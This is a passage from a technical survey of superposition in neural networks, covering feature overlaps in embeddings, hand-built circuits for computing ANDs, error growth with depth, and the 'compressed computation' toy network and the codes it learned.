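For simpler models of language, we can predict the overlaps directly from word counts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on which words appear near it. With enough dimensions, the inner product of two words' vectors is approximately

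$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their individual probabilities. Words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts have an overlap of about 0.7, and words that do so half as often have one of about −0.7.

If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, this formula arranges the months in a circle. Karkada and colleagues found this circle in word embeddings and inside large language models. They deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of a 25,000-word vocabulary. The circle remained in 1,000-dimensional embeddings because words such as "ski" and "beach" still carried information about the time of year. The overlap between two features can therefore depend on many other features, and how often the two occur together may not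 predict it. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those among musical chords, which produce the circle of fifths.

Circles can form for reasons other than co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, on data where each pair of numbers occurs only once. Its number representations still contained circles, because the network used sines and cosines to do the addition. Before attributing a circle to co-occurrence, one therefore has to check whether the arrangement matches the correlations in the data.

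Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, draw a related distinction. They call interference incidental when unrelated features share dimensions to save space, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, which rarely appear together. They call it structural when the shared space reflects a relationship, as with the days of the week. Their method starts from the frame operator,

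$$F = \sum_i w_i w_i^\top,$$

an m-by-m matrix that divides the activation space into perpendicular eigenspaces. Two features can overlap only through eigenspaces in which both have a component. For each feature, the spectral measure records what fraction of its squared length lies in each eigenspace.

In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails form an antipodal pair on a third axis. The frame operator has eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the axis, so the method recovers the two groups even after the space is rotated or the labels are shuffled. The reciprocals of these eigenvalues are the features' dimensionalities, 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the pair. If the dimensionalities of all features add up to m, the code splits into perpendicular blocks and every feature lies in a single eigenspace. Ivanov and colleagues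 found totals close to m in 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, but they have not yet shown that this holds in language models.

The spectrum cannot separate incidental from structural interference without information about the data. Shuffling the feature labels leaves the frame operator unchanged, so a triangle of features for three unrelated topics has the same eigenvalues as a triangle for rock, paper and scissors. The method also finds no groups in the linear baseline above. When the overlaps form a projector of rank m, the frame operator is the identity matrix, and every feature lies in a single eigenspace, the whole activation space.

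### Overlaps that two models share

It is easier to test whether an overlap is an accident of one training run, because researchers can look for it in another model. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared two small language models from different developers, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 dictionary entries per layer component and measured the cosine between the directions of every pair of entries. A language model wrote a short description of each entry, and they used the similarity between descriptions to measure how related two entries seemed.

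The researchers looked for pairs of features with an overlap above 0.4 but a description similarity below 0.2, and kept those with a counterpart in the other model. This gave 459,229 shared pairs. Two language models then judged whether the features in each pair had some less obvious connection. At least one judge found a connection in only 27.7% of pairs. One pair joined "Beethoven" to expressions of frustration, which both judges called unrelated. Another joined playing cards to studies in economics, probably because a well-known economist is named Card.

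In a separate test, a judge compared two pairs of features whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. One pair overlapped strongly, and the other had an overlap below 0.1. The judge chose the strongly overlapping pair as more related in 64.3% of 3,800 comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these strong overlaps therefore reflect a connection that the descriptions miss, but the effect is modest.

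These overlaps are too large for a random code. Pythia-70M has 512-dimensional activations, in which random directions typically overlap by about 0.044. An overlap of 0.4 is nine times as large and would almost certainly not occur among the 537 million pairs in one dictionary. It could still arise by a different kind of accident, if two features happened to start close together and training then pulled them closer.

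Such an accident in one model would not make the same pair overlap in another, because each network starts from its own random draw. If a fraction q of pairs overlapped by accident in each model, only about q² would do so in both. Any excess over that must come from something the models share, such as similar text or a similar way of splitting words into pieces. The count of 459,229 does not show how large this excess is, because some pairs would match by chance and matching by description is imprecise.

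The sparse autoencoders could also be part of the shared cause. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained them on toy data with known feature directions and found that they mix the directions of correlated features when allowed too few active entries, with the same sign as the correlation. Autoencoders for two models trained on similar text could therefore show similar overlaps even if the models' own feature directions did not overlap.

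Gong and colleagues also ran a test that needs no dictionary for the larger model. They put words linked to overlapping features in the small models in front of prompts for Llama 3.1 (in two sizes) and Gemma 2, and counted how often words from a target category, such as places or animals, entered the 30 most likely next words. The linked words had a significantly larger effect than random words in 15 of 24 comparisons, which covered eight categories in each of the three models. The differences ranged from −2 to +6 percentage points, and colors showed no significant effect in any model. This is evidence that some interference transfers from the small models to larger ones, though weakly and unevenly.

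Stevinson and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from image classifiers, where they could read the class directions from the weights without a sparse autoencoder. They trained networks from different random starts on four sets of images. The pattern of overlaps between classes correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across starts, so the data largely determined the pattern.

However, data can determine how much features overlap without making the overlap helpful. In one version of the toy task of finding the class with the most evidence, inputs for certain pairs of classes always became active together. The network gave those pairs perpendicular directions, whereas the text autoencoder moved co-occurring words closer together. The tasks probably explain the difference. Evidence for a related word helps when rebuilding a list of words, but crosstalk between two active classes makes them harder to compare.

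### When the correlations break

Constructive interference depends on test inputs having the same correlations as the training data. In the linear network, suppose a word with $P_{ii}$ = 0.1 appears in a passage that fits the subspace, so its reading is exactly 1. Deleting that word alone lowers its reading to 0.9, when it should be 0. Adding the word to an unrelated passage raises its reading from 0 to 0.1, when it should be 1. Both readings are wrong by 0.9, the amount that crosstalk contributed to the original reading.

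The text network reduces false readings with its bias and ReLU, but it can't recover a word that reads too low in an unfamiliar context. For example, "Christmas" reads only about 0.2 when it appears alone. An attacker could exploit either kind of error by choosing unnatural combinations of words.

The size of the effect in language models is also uncertain. Prieto and colleagues mostly studied an autoencoder with one compressed layer and a tied readout, trained only to rebuild its input. They found similar clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list words that had already appeared, which is much the same task. The 20-line blocks they used also matter, because longer blocks strengthen correlations between words. A language model that predicts the next word may need to distinguish "December" from "Christmas" more often than the autoencoder does.

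A bound that assumes independent errors can be too pessimistic or too optimistic here. In a projector, the squared entries of row i add up to $P_{ii}$, so the squared overlaps with other features add up to $P_{ii}(1 - P_{ii})$. With $P_{ii}$ = 0.1 and independent features of equal variance, the typical crosstalk would be √0.09, or 0.3 times a feature's typical deviation. The signal would be only 0.1 times that deviation, so by this estimate the feature would be unreadable. For data in the subspace, the crosstalk is 0.9 times the deviation, three times the estimate, but the reading is perfect. For the passage with its word deleted, the error is also 0.9, so the estimate is too optimistic.

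For a linear readout, the covariances between features correct the average. If $c_j$ is the coefficient of feature j in the error of one reading, the mean squared error is

$$\sum_{j,k} c_j c_k\, \mathrm{Cov}(f_j, f_k).$$

Assuming independence keeps only the terms with j = k. For 10,000 words, the full formula needs about 50 million covariances, which can be estimated from text. After a ReLU, covariances no longer determine the exact average, which depends on the whole distribution of the errors.

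We can also bound the projector's error on individual inputs. Its total squared error on any input is the squared distance between that input and the subspace, however many features are active. Adding a ReLU with the same bias cannot increase this error, because the true word values are never negative. The bound requires a limit on that distance, and a sample of ordinary text cannot establish the limit for inputs chosen by an attacker.

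## Hand-built networks that rely on random directions

In the autoencoders described so far, training arranged the overlaps. Some researchers have instead designed networks by hand, using randomly drawn feature directions, and calculated how much crosstalk these networks can tolerate. Their results are the best argument that crosstalk can be harmless even when the directions aren't carefully arranged.

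### Associative memories

The idea is older than the study of superposition. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns of +1s and −1s across m neurons and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged copy. For n patterns ξ¹ to ξⁿ, the Hebbian rule sets the weight between neurons i and j to

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu,$$

so neurons that agree in most patterns push each other toward the same value. Each neuron then repeatedly takes the sign of its total input. If the network is currently in pattern 1, the input to neuron i is approximately

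$$\xi_i^1 + \sum_{\mu \neq 1} \xi_i^\mu\, \frac{\xi^\mu \cdot \xi^1}{m}.$$

The first term keeps the neuron at its correct value. The rest is crosstalk. Each other pattern contributes its overlap with pattern 1, which is typically about 1/√m. If the patterns are random, these contributions have independent signs, so the crosstalk behaves like Gaussian noise with standard deviation √(n/m). A neuron flips only if its crosstalk has the opposite sign to its correct value and a magnitude greater than 1.

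With 0.138 patterns per neuron, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.37, and only about 0.4% of neurons flip in the first step. But those neurons then send wrong signals to the others through the same weights. In 1985, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that the errors stay contained up to about 0.138 patterns per neuron, where roughly 1.6% of neurons end up wrong. Beyond that, recall fails abruptly. The one-step noise estimate is accurate but doesn't predict this failure, because it leaves out how the first errors affect later steps.

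The pseudoinverse rule cancels the crosstalk instead. It makes the weight matrix the projector onto the space the patterns span, which leaves every stored pattern unchanged. This requires linearly independent patterns, so n can be at most m. At n = m, the projector leaves every state unchanged, so the network no longer repairs damaged patterns.

When a layer is in superposition, its feature directions can't be linearly independent, so this remedy doesn't work. The designs below use sparsity and a nonlinear step instead.

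### Computing every AND with shared neurons

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues asked how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of n features. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the AND of two features a and b is 1 only if both are 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) gives the exact answer for one pair, but with 10,000 features, using one neuron per pair would take about 50 million neurons.

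Their layer shares neurons among the pairs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, with each connection having weight 1 with a small probability q and weight 0 otherwise. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are active, in which case it outputs the number of active features minus 1. To read the AND of a and b, one averages the outputs of the roughly q²m neurons whose subsets contain both.

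If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. Other active features in the same subsets raise the average by about q(k − 2). If only one of the two is active, the reading should be 0 but is about q(k − 1). If neither is active, a neuron doesn't respond unless at least two other features in its subset are active, so the reading is only about q²k²/2.

None of this crosstalk is negative, so it never cancels. The construction works because such coincidences are rare and because averages over many independent random connections stay close to their expected values. The chance that an average strays far from its expected value falls exponentially with the number of neurons averaged. With enough neurons per pair, that chance remains small even when multiplied by the number of pairs.

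For example, suppose a layer has a million neurons and 10,000 input features, 20 of them active, with q = 1%. About 100 neurons contain any given pair of features. Their average reading is 1.18 if both features are active, 0.19 if one is, and 0.02 if neither is, so a threshold separates the true ANDs from the false ones. The layer has about one neuron for every 50 pairs.

Hänni and colleagues let q shrink as the layer widens, and conclude that for a fixed k, a width of order log⁸n/ε² keeps every error below ε. This width grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, but the difference only matters for enormous n. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, log⁸n (base 2) is already about 25 billion.

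Hänni and colleagues also show that the connections can be random, since a layer with Gaussian weights and no bias makes every AND readable. The readout for a and b adds the outputs of neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. If a is absent, its weights don't affect the outputs, and because their signs are random, the additions and subtractions cancel on average. If a and b are the only active features and the weights have standard deviation 1, neurons with matching signs output 0.80 on average and the others 0.33. The readout rescales this difference to 1, the value of the AND when both features are active.

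Other active features make this difference smaller and the noise larger, so the relative error is roughly proportional to k/√m. With 20 active features, keeping the typical error to 0.1 takes roughly 300,000 neurons. Since a random layer makes ANDs readable without any training, finding an AND in a trained network with a probe is weak evidence that the network uses it.

### Why errors grow with depth

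In a deep network, one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so reading errors can build up. A deep construction therefore has to keep each reading within a fixed error of 0 or 1. Separability, meaning that some threshold on a linear reading distinguishes present from absent, is too weak a condition. Hänni and colleagues give an example in which two features are separable but no ReLU layer can make their AND separable, because the present and absent cases lie arbitrarily close together and a ReLU layer can only increase distances by a limited factor.

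Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq, in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), explain where the errors come from. They embed n small circuits, each d neurons wide, in one network with m neurons per layer, and assume that only k circuits are active on any input. Signals from the active circuits leak into inactive ones, pass through their weights, and return to the active circuits in the next layer as noise. All n circuits contribute to this noise, not only the k active ones.

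Without suppression, the error grows by a factor of about √(nd/m) per layer. If the circuits have 10,000 neurons in total and the network has 1,000 per layer, the factor is about 3.2, and a 1% error becomes as large as the signal after four layers.

Linsefors and Bushnaq prevent this by requiring inactive circuits to ignore small inputs. The ReLU then keeps a neuron at zero unless an active circuit uses it, which blocks most paths for the noise. At layer l, the typical error in an active circuit is about

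$$\frac{d}{m}\sqrt{(l-1)\,k\,n},$$

ignoring constant factors. For 10,000 circuits of width 1, with 20 active and m = 1,000, this is 0.45 at layer 2 and reaches 1 at layer 6. The errors still accumulate, but like the square root of the depth instead of exponentially.

This estimate assumes that the errors from different circuits are unrelated. For that to hold, the network has to change which circuits share neurons from each layer to the next. Otherwise, noise keeps returning to the circuits it came from, and the errors become much larger. Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed this only when they programmed an example. They also allocate neurons using a rule based on prime factors, rather than fully at random. The rule ensures that neurons from two different circuits never share more than one network neuron, which limits the worst possible leak between them.

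### Resetting the errors

The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues removes accumulated errors by rewriting the features in a new code. Each feature gets a new random vector whose entries are mostly zero. Each entry is nonzero with probability 1/√(mk), and nonzero entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The layer reads each feature with the old readout, multiplies the feature's new vector by that reading, and adds up the results. It then rounds the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. A sum of ReLUs can do this rounding by forming a staircase that is flat within ⅓ of each whole number.

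Perfect readings would make every total a whole number. Errors in the readings shift the totals, but rounding removes the shifts completely if each is below ⅓. The next readout still picks up crosstalk between the new directions, of about √(k/m) up to logarithmic factors. A neuron that three or more active features share can go beyond the range of the staircase, but this is rare enough to add little error.

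The limit on this layer comes from the inactive features. Each neuron collects reading errors from about n/√(mk) features. Because the signs in the new code are random, these errors partly cancel, and a typical shift is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\sqrt{k}}{m^{3/2}}}$$

if each reading has an error of about √(k/m). The shift stays small only if n grows no faster than m^{3/2}, which is why the published result has this exponent.

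This requirement is hard to meet at realistic sizes. With n = 10,000, m = 1,000 and k = 20, every neuron collects an error of about 0.14 from each of 71 features, for a typical total shift of 1.2, so rounding produces mostly wrong numbers. Reducing the typical shift to a quarter of the limit would take about 35,000 neurons, more than the 10,000 features. With 20 active features, this particular layer needs fewer neurons than features only when there are more than about 400,000 features.

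Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with correction layers to imitate any deep logical circuit in which at most k values are 1 at each stage. They state that a network of width about n^{2/3}k² (up to logarithmic factors) and twice the circuit's depth can imitate a circuit of width n on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

The proof of this result is a sketch. The appendix, parts of which are still in note form, leaves out the argument for splitting a general circuit into manageable pieces. The paper also gives inconsistent widths for computing all ANDs when the inputs are themselves in superposition, with n^{2/3} in the abstract and √n in a theorem. The argument for random Gaussian layers is more complete. The calculation above makes the deep-circuit rate plausible, but it hasn't yet been fully proved.

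### Exact recovery with a sparser code

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, remove the errors at every stage by a simpler method. They write each of n features, with values 0 or 1, to a random set of about log n neurons, and read it by averaging those neurons. The average is at least 1 for an active feature. Two random sets rarely share more than a few neurons, so each active feature adds at most about 1/log n to the average for an absent one. If n is large enough and at most two features are active, a threshold at ½ therefore recovers every feature exactly.

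To compute with this code, they first design each step as if every feature had its own neuron. They then multiply the large matrices for reading, computing and rewriting into a single m-by-m matrix, so the finished network never contains a layer of width n. In the simplest task, rearranging the features into a given order, crosstalk from all the readings adds about n log²n/m² to each neuron. This stays below ¼ if m is a large enough multiple of √n log n, and a few ReLU steps turn the result back into exact whole numbers.

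The simplest case for ANDs is when each feature appears in at most one AND. Each output gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs write to that set. A bias of −1 leaves a signal only if both inputs are active. Features that appear in many ANDs would cause too much overlap between these sets, so Adler and Shavit handle them separately with a different code. The whole network computes any chosen list of n′ ANDs using on the order of √n′ log n′ neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. Because the output is exact, any number of these networks can run in sequence without accumulating errors.

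Keeping this guarantee with k active features multiplies the required width by a factor of order k2ᵏ log n. For k = 20, k2ᵏ alone is about 21 million.

Adler and Shavit also prove a lower bound by counting. A network whose weights can be set to compute any ordered list of n′ ANDs needs different weights for each list, and specifying a list takes on the order of n′ log n′ bits. If the network has a constant number of m-by-m weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight, m must be at least of order √(n′ log n′). A similar bound holds if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction, below half, of a suitable set of inputs. Specifying a rearrangement of 10,000 features takes about 118,000 bits, so a single matrix with one bit per weight would need at least 345 neurons.

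This argument doesn't depend on how the feature directions are chosen, so it applies to structured codes as well as random ones. The random construction is within a factor of about √(log n′) of the limit. Ignoring constants, that factor is roughly 3 for 10,000 outputs. For this family of tasks, with very few active features, even the best arrangement of directions could save only a modest number of neurons.

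Shi and colleagues explain that the universal-AND layer, which makes about n²/2 ANDs readable with far fewer neurons, doesn't violate the lower bound because it performs a different task. The layer always computes the same complete list, so its weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute, and a separate readout selects a particular AND afterward. The bound applies to networks that must be able to produce any requested list in a requested order, as a layer must when it prepares specific inputs for the next one.

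### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

When features have random directions, the crosstalk in a reading depends greatly on how the active features are chosen. Suppose there are 10,000 random unit directions in 1,000 dimensions, with 20 features active at value 1 and each feature read along its own direction. If the active features are chosen independently of the overlaps between directions, the square-root rule gives a typical crosstalk of √20 × 0.032, or about 0.14.

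With a threshold at ½, an error requires crosstalk 3.5 times its typical size. This is rare for any one feature, but with 10,000 features, about two absent ones are read as present on an average input. Present features are almost never read as absent, because there are only 20 of them. Widening the layer to about 1,800 dimensions would reduce the false readings to about one per hundred inputs. These figures come from a Gaussian approximation, which closely matched the measured failure rates in Vompa's simulations of random codes when failures were rare.

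Even though the overlaps are random, somebody who knows the directions can make a particular absent feature read as present by choosing which other features to activate. Among its 10,000 overlaps with other features, the 20 largest average about 0.10. Activating those 20 features gives a reading of about 2, twice that of a feature that is really there. Five well-chosen features are usually enough to push the reading past ½.

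Protecting a typical feature from the 20 others that interfere with it most would take more than 16,000 dimensions, while giving all 10,000 features their own dimension would take only 10,000. A different code or linear readout wouldn't avoid the problem, because the near-k² lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies to every code and linear readout. They extend the bound to features with values 0 and 1 that a readout only has to classify as present or absent, so adding a threshold doesn't help much either.

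The theorems of Hänni and colleagues are stronger than this example may suggest. For a fixed k, there are fewer than nᵏ possible inputs, and the chance that a random draw of the weights fails on a given input falls faster than any power of n. So once n is large enough, some draw works for every input, including inputs that an attacker chooses after seeing the weights. A network with 20 active features and 1,000 dimensions is far too small for this. The deep-circuit result also excludes a negligible fraction of inputs, which an attacker could search for.

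Much of the weakness comes from reading every feature in a single step. Decoders from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse data from few measurements, search for the sparsest set of features that explains the activations. With random directions, they can recover every combination of k active features exactly from a width of order k log(n/k). Vompa notes that transformers can do iterative decoding of this kind. A network that did so could use random directions and still resist chosen inputs, but a bound on its behavior would have to cover the whole decoding procedure.

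### Whether training finds such weights

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them or that a trained network's directions resemble random draws. Training might find a different solution. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), small networks trained on the universal-AND problem learned a dense circuit instead of the sparse one that Hänni and colleagues designed.

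Based on these constructions, Linsefors and Bushnaq expect circuits to use only small subsets of neurons, because every connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. The worst of that noise first appears in the second layer, so controlling it does little to help a one-layer network. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors found that one-layer networks learned sparse connections when trained on inputs with added noise, but not when trained on clean inputs.

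## A trained network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons

Three groups of researchers have studied one small network long enough to compare the code it learned in training with random alternatives. In the first version, the network's apparent success depended on random overlaps that its designers had added for another purpose.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a network with 50 neurons to test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Each input has 100 features, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1. For every feature value x, the network has to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection supplies the x by adding the input to the neurons' output, so the 50 neurons have to supply the 100 ReLUs.

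A simple solution gives 50 features one neuron each and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06, using several neurons for each feature. It therefore seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution might depend less on sparsity than superposition should, so they gave it a separate name, compressed computation.

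### How random overlaps became part of the task

The network doesn't receive the 100 features directly. A fixed embedding gives each feature a random unit vector in 1,000 dimensions, and the network reads its output for each feature along the same vector. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that this changes the task. Let E be the matrix whose columns are the 100 random vectors, and let x now stand for the whole list of feature values. The residual connection contributes $E^\top E x$ to the output, although the target contains exactly x. The neurons have to make up the difference, so their real target is

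$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - E^\top E.$$

The mixing matrix M has zeros on its diagonal, and each other entry is minus the overlap between two random vectors. These overlaps are typically about 0.03. The network can learn them like any other regularity in the data, even though they look like negligible noise, because the embedding stays fixed throughout training.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain network on this target with different choices of M. When M was zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it on the clean target. Random matrices unrelated to any embedding worked about as well as the original one. The loss fell as the entries of M grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose as they grew larger.

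The extra term helps because it makes some directions in the input more important than others. When one feature is active with a positive value, the 50 neurons act as a linear map of rank at most 50 and should match the map I + M. If M is zero, the error is the same whichever 50 of the 100 directions the neurons miss. A nonzero M stretches the target in some directions and shrinks it in others, so the neurons can cover the stretched ones. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' weights lay mostly in the space of the top 50 eigenvectors of M.

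A rough calculation supports this explanation. If M is random and symmetric, and neurons stay off when a feature is negative, the loss is lowest, at about 0.063, when the entries of M are typically about 0.028. Both numbers are close to the measured ones. The random embedding's overlaps are about that large, so Braun and colleagues had picked nearly the best number of dimensions for this effect. They chose 1,000 because narrower embeddings, which have larger overlaps, gave worse results.

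The exact mechanism is still unknown. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from M alone. These weights also beat the simple solution but didn't match the trained network. Shi and colleagues point out that the published curves come from single training runs without error bars. The algebra doesn't depend on those runs, though, and it shows the original comparison was unfair because the network and the simple solution were solving different problems.

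### Why the loss matters

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). Each feature was active with probability 0.02, for an average of two per input. The network learned only half the features when trained on squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error.

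The Welch floor explains why squared error gives so little reason to share neurons. For 100 features and 50 neurons, the floor on the mean squared overlap is about 0.0101. Suppose one feature is active with value 1, and the network outputs g for it. The crosstalk on the other 99 outputs then has a total squared size of at least 99 × 0.0101 × g², or g², averaged over features. The total squared error is at least

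$$(1-g)^2 + g^2,$$

which is smallest at g = ½, where it equals ½. Learning half the features perfectly and dropping the others also gives an average of ½. Sharing neurons therefore can't win on inputs with one active feature, however well training arranges the code. Inputs with several active features presumably break the tie, because shared neurons can make new errors on them and dedicated neurons can't.

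The fourth power penalizes one large error far more than many small ones, and crosstalk consists of many small ones. If it is spread evenly, each of the other 99 outputs is off by about 0.1g, and the total fourth-power error is

$$(1-g)^4 + 0.0101\,g^4.$$

This is smallest at g ≈ 0.82, where it is about 0.006, while dropping half the features still gives ½. The trained networks came close to this value of g. With one active feature, they output about 0.81 times the correct value, and this factor was almost the same for all 100 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this attenuation as a response to interference, since lowering the active output also lowers its crosstalk on all the others.

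The simple solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times the trained network's. This gap is smaller than the formula suggests, probably because real crosstalk is uneven and many inputs have more than one active feature.

Sharing neurons increases the squared error. At g = 0.82, the first formula gives 0.71, or 1.4 times the minimum. Borobia and colleagues trained networks on the same task with each loss, and those trained on the fourth power had 1.43 times the squared error of the others. The better choice of network therefore depends on whether a user minds a few complete failures more than many slight errors.

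Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 instead of four, and all of them spread the error evenly. The standard deviation of the error across features was between 3% and 5% of its mean, compared with almost 100% for squared error. The solution was the same when they added the random embedding back, still without the residual connection. It was also the same when they read the output in a way that completely removes the embedding's crosstalk, which rules out the explanation that overturned the original result.

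### The code that training found

The weights from features to neurons fall into two clearly separate groups. Each feature has large positive weights, of about 0.34, to between five and seven neurons, which are called its codeword. Its weights to all the other neurons are slightly negative, at about −0.02. When a single feature is active with a positive value, its codeword neurons turn on and the ReLU keeps the others at zero. A negative value turns on only the neurons outside the codeword, and only very weakly. It can still cause errors by reducing the activation of a neuron in another active feature's codeword.

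This resembles the random connections in the networks that Hänni and colleagues designed by hand, but is much more regular. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. If training had made each connection independently at random, with the same overall frequency, that number would typically differ from the mean of 11 by about three.

To check that the network identifies features by their codewords, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced onto the codeword neurons of another. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. The largest output was always the second feature's, so which neurons are on matters more than exactly how strongly they are on.

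The readout is close to a constant multiple of the pseudoinverse of the input weights. The cosine similarity between the two matrices, each flattened into a vector, is 0.996. When the researchers replaced the trained readout with this scaled pseudoinverse, the loss rose by 15%. When they imposed the same form from the start of training, the loss was 5% higher than with the trained readout. Most of the 15% increase therefore came from changing the readout after the input weights had adapted to the trained one.

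*Neural networks learn Bloom filters* reports a similar code in a network trained on a different task, marking which inputs are active regardless of their strength. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records each item by switching on several positions in a shared list. This network also assigns each input a sparse set of neurons, and its mechanism, too, is only partly understood.

### Replacing the trained code with random ones

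Because the codewords are simple, the researchers could swap in others and measure how much the arrangement matters. They described a network by its codewords and three numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it, and the scale of the pseudoinverse readout. They then fitted these three numbers for different kinds of codes.

The random codes gave each feature a fixed number of randomly chosen neurons. The regular codes also gave every neuron the same number of features. The overlap of two codewords is the number of neurons they share. For some codes of each kind, the researchers reduced the overlaps by repeatedly swapping the neurons of two randomly chosen connections, keeping each swap unless it increased the sum of squared overlaps. The designed codes below have five neurons per feature.

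| Codewords | Weights and readout | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Three fitted numbers | 1.90 |
| Regular | Three fitted numbers | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | Three fitted numbers | 1.36 |
| Regular, overlaps reduced | Three fitted numbers | 1.12 |
| Trained | Three fitted numbers | 1.13 |
| Trained | Three fitted numbers for the input, readout trained freely | 1.06 |
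| Trained | Input weights fitted one by one, pseudoinverse readout | 1.05 |
| Trained | All weights as trained | 1.00 |

A random code achieves most of the trained network's improvement over the simple solution. Its loss is 1.90 times the trained network's, while the simple solution's loss is 28 times the trained network's. Because the loss depends on the fourth power of the error, these ratios exaggerate the differences in error size. If all errors grew in proportion, the random code's errors would be only 17% larger than the trained network's, and the simple solution's would be 2.3 times as large. Assuming random codewords would therefore overestimate this network's errors, but not by much.

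Most of the remaining gap closes once the code is regular and has few large overlaps. The number of features on each neuron fixes the average overlap, so overlaps can't be eliminated, but a well-chosen code can prevent pairs of features from sharing two or more neurons. In a random code with five neurons per feature, about 7% of pairs share that many. These pairs cause the largest errors, which the fourth power penalizes most.

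This may also be why five neurons per feature worked best. One hundred codewords of five neurons contain 1,000 pairs of neurons, and 50 neurons form 1,225 different pairs, so there are enough pairs for no two codewords to share one. One hundred codewords of six neurons contain 1,500 pairs, so some pairs must repeat.

The codewords that training found don't seem to be special, since a designed regular code did marginally better when each had only three fitted parameters. The last 12% or so of the loss comes from differences among the weights and from the readout differing slightly from the pseudoinverse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can explain only part of this. Neurons in more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the weights. But when the researchers fitted the weights one by one for a regular code, where every neuron is in the same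 number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much.

It is also unclear how far the same mechanism extends. In a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the error was again spread fairly evenly, but the researchers didn't check whether the network used the same kind of code.

### Dense circuits for ANDs

Training doesn't always produce sparse codewords. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained networks to make the AND of every pair of 100 inputs readable, typically with 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. In the resulting circuit, every neuron has a substantial weight from every input and contributes to every AND.

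Each neuron's weights take only two values. In a representative case, about three quarters of them are 0.1 and the rest are −0.25, with no visible pattern in which inputs get which weight. Sorting the neurons by their weights from two inputs shows how these weights produce an AND. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the neurons output the following.

| Active inputs | Both weights positive | First positive, second negative | First negative, second positive | Both weights negative |
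|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active inputs disturb all these values. Because the weights look random and the inputs are nearly independent, Newgas treats the disturbance as independent noise that averages out over many neurons. He estimates that the typical error is proportional to k/√m, as it is for a layer with random Gaussian weights.

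This estimate implies that, in very wide layers with few active inputs, the dense circuit is more accurate than the sparse design of Hänni and colleagues. It is less informative about the networks that Newgas trained, because with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula for the sparse design connects each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs, which isn't sparse. Weight decay is another likely reason the trained networks are dense, since it favors many small weights over a few large ones.

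The exact arrangement matters little here as well. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar readout emerged. Learning the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. But the circuit needs sparse inputs. With ten or more active out of 100, training began to produce cruder solutions, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions added the two inputs together.

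The AND and ReLU networks differ in their task, loss, use of weight decay and number of neurons per input, so comparing them can't show which of these differences makes a circuit sparse or dense.

### What one can bound with the weights in hand

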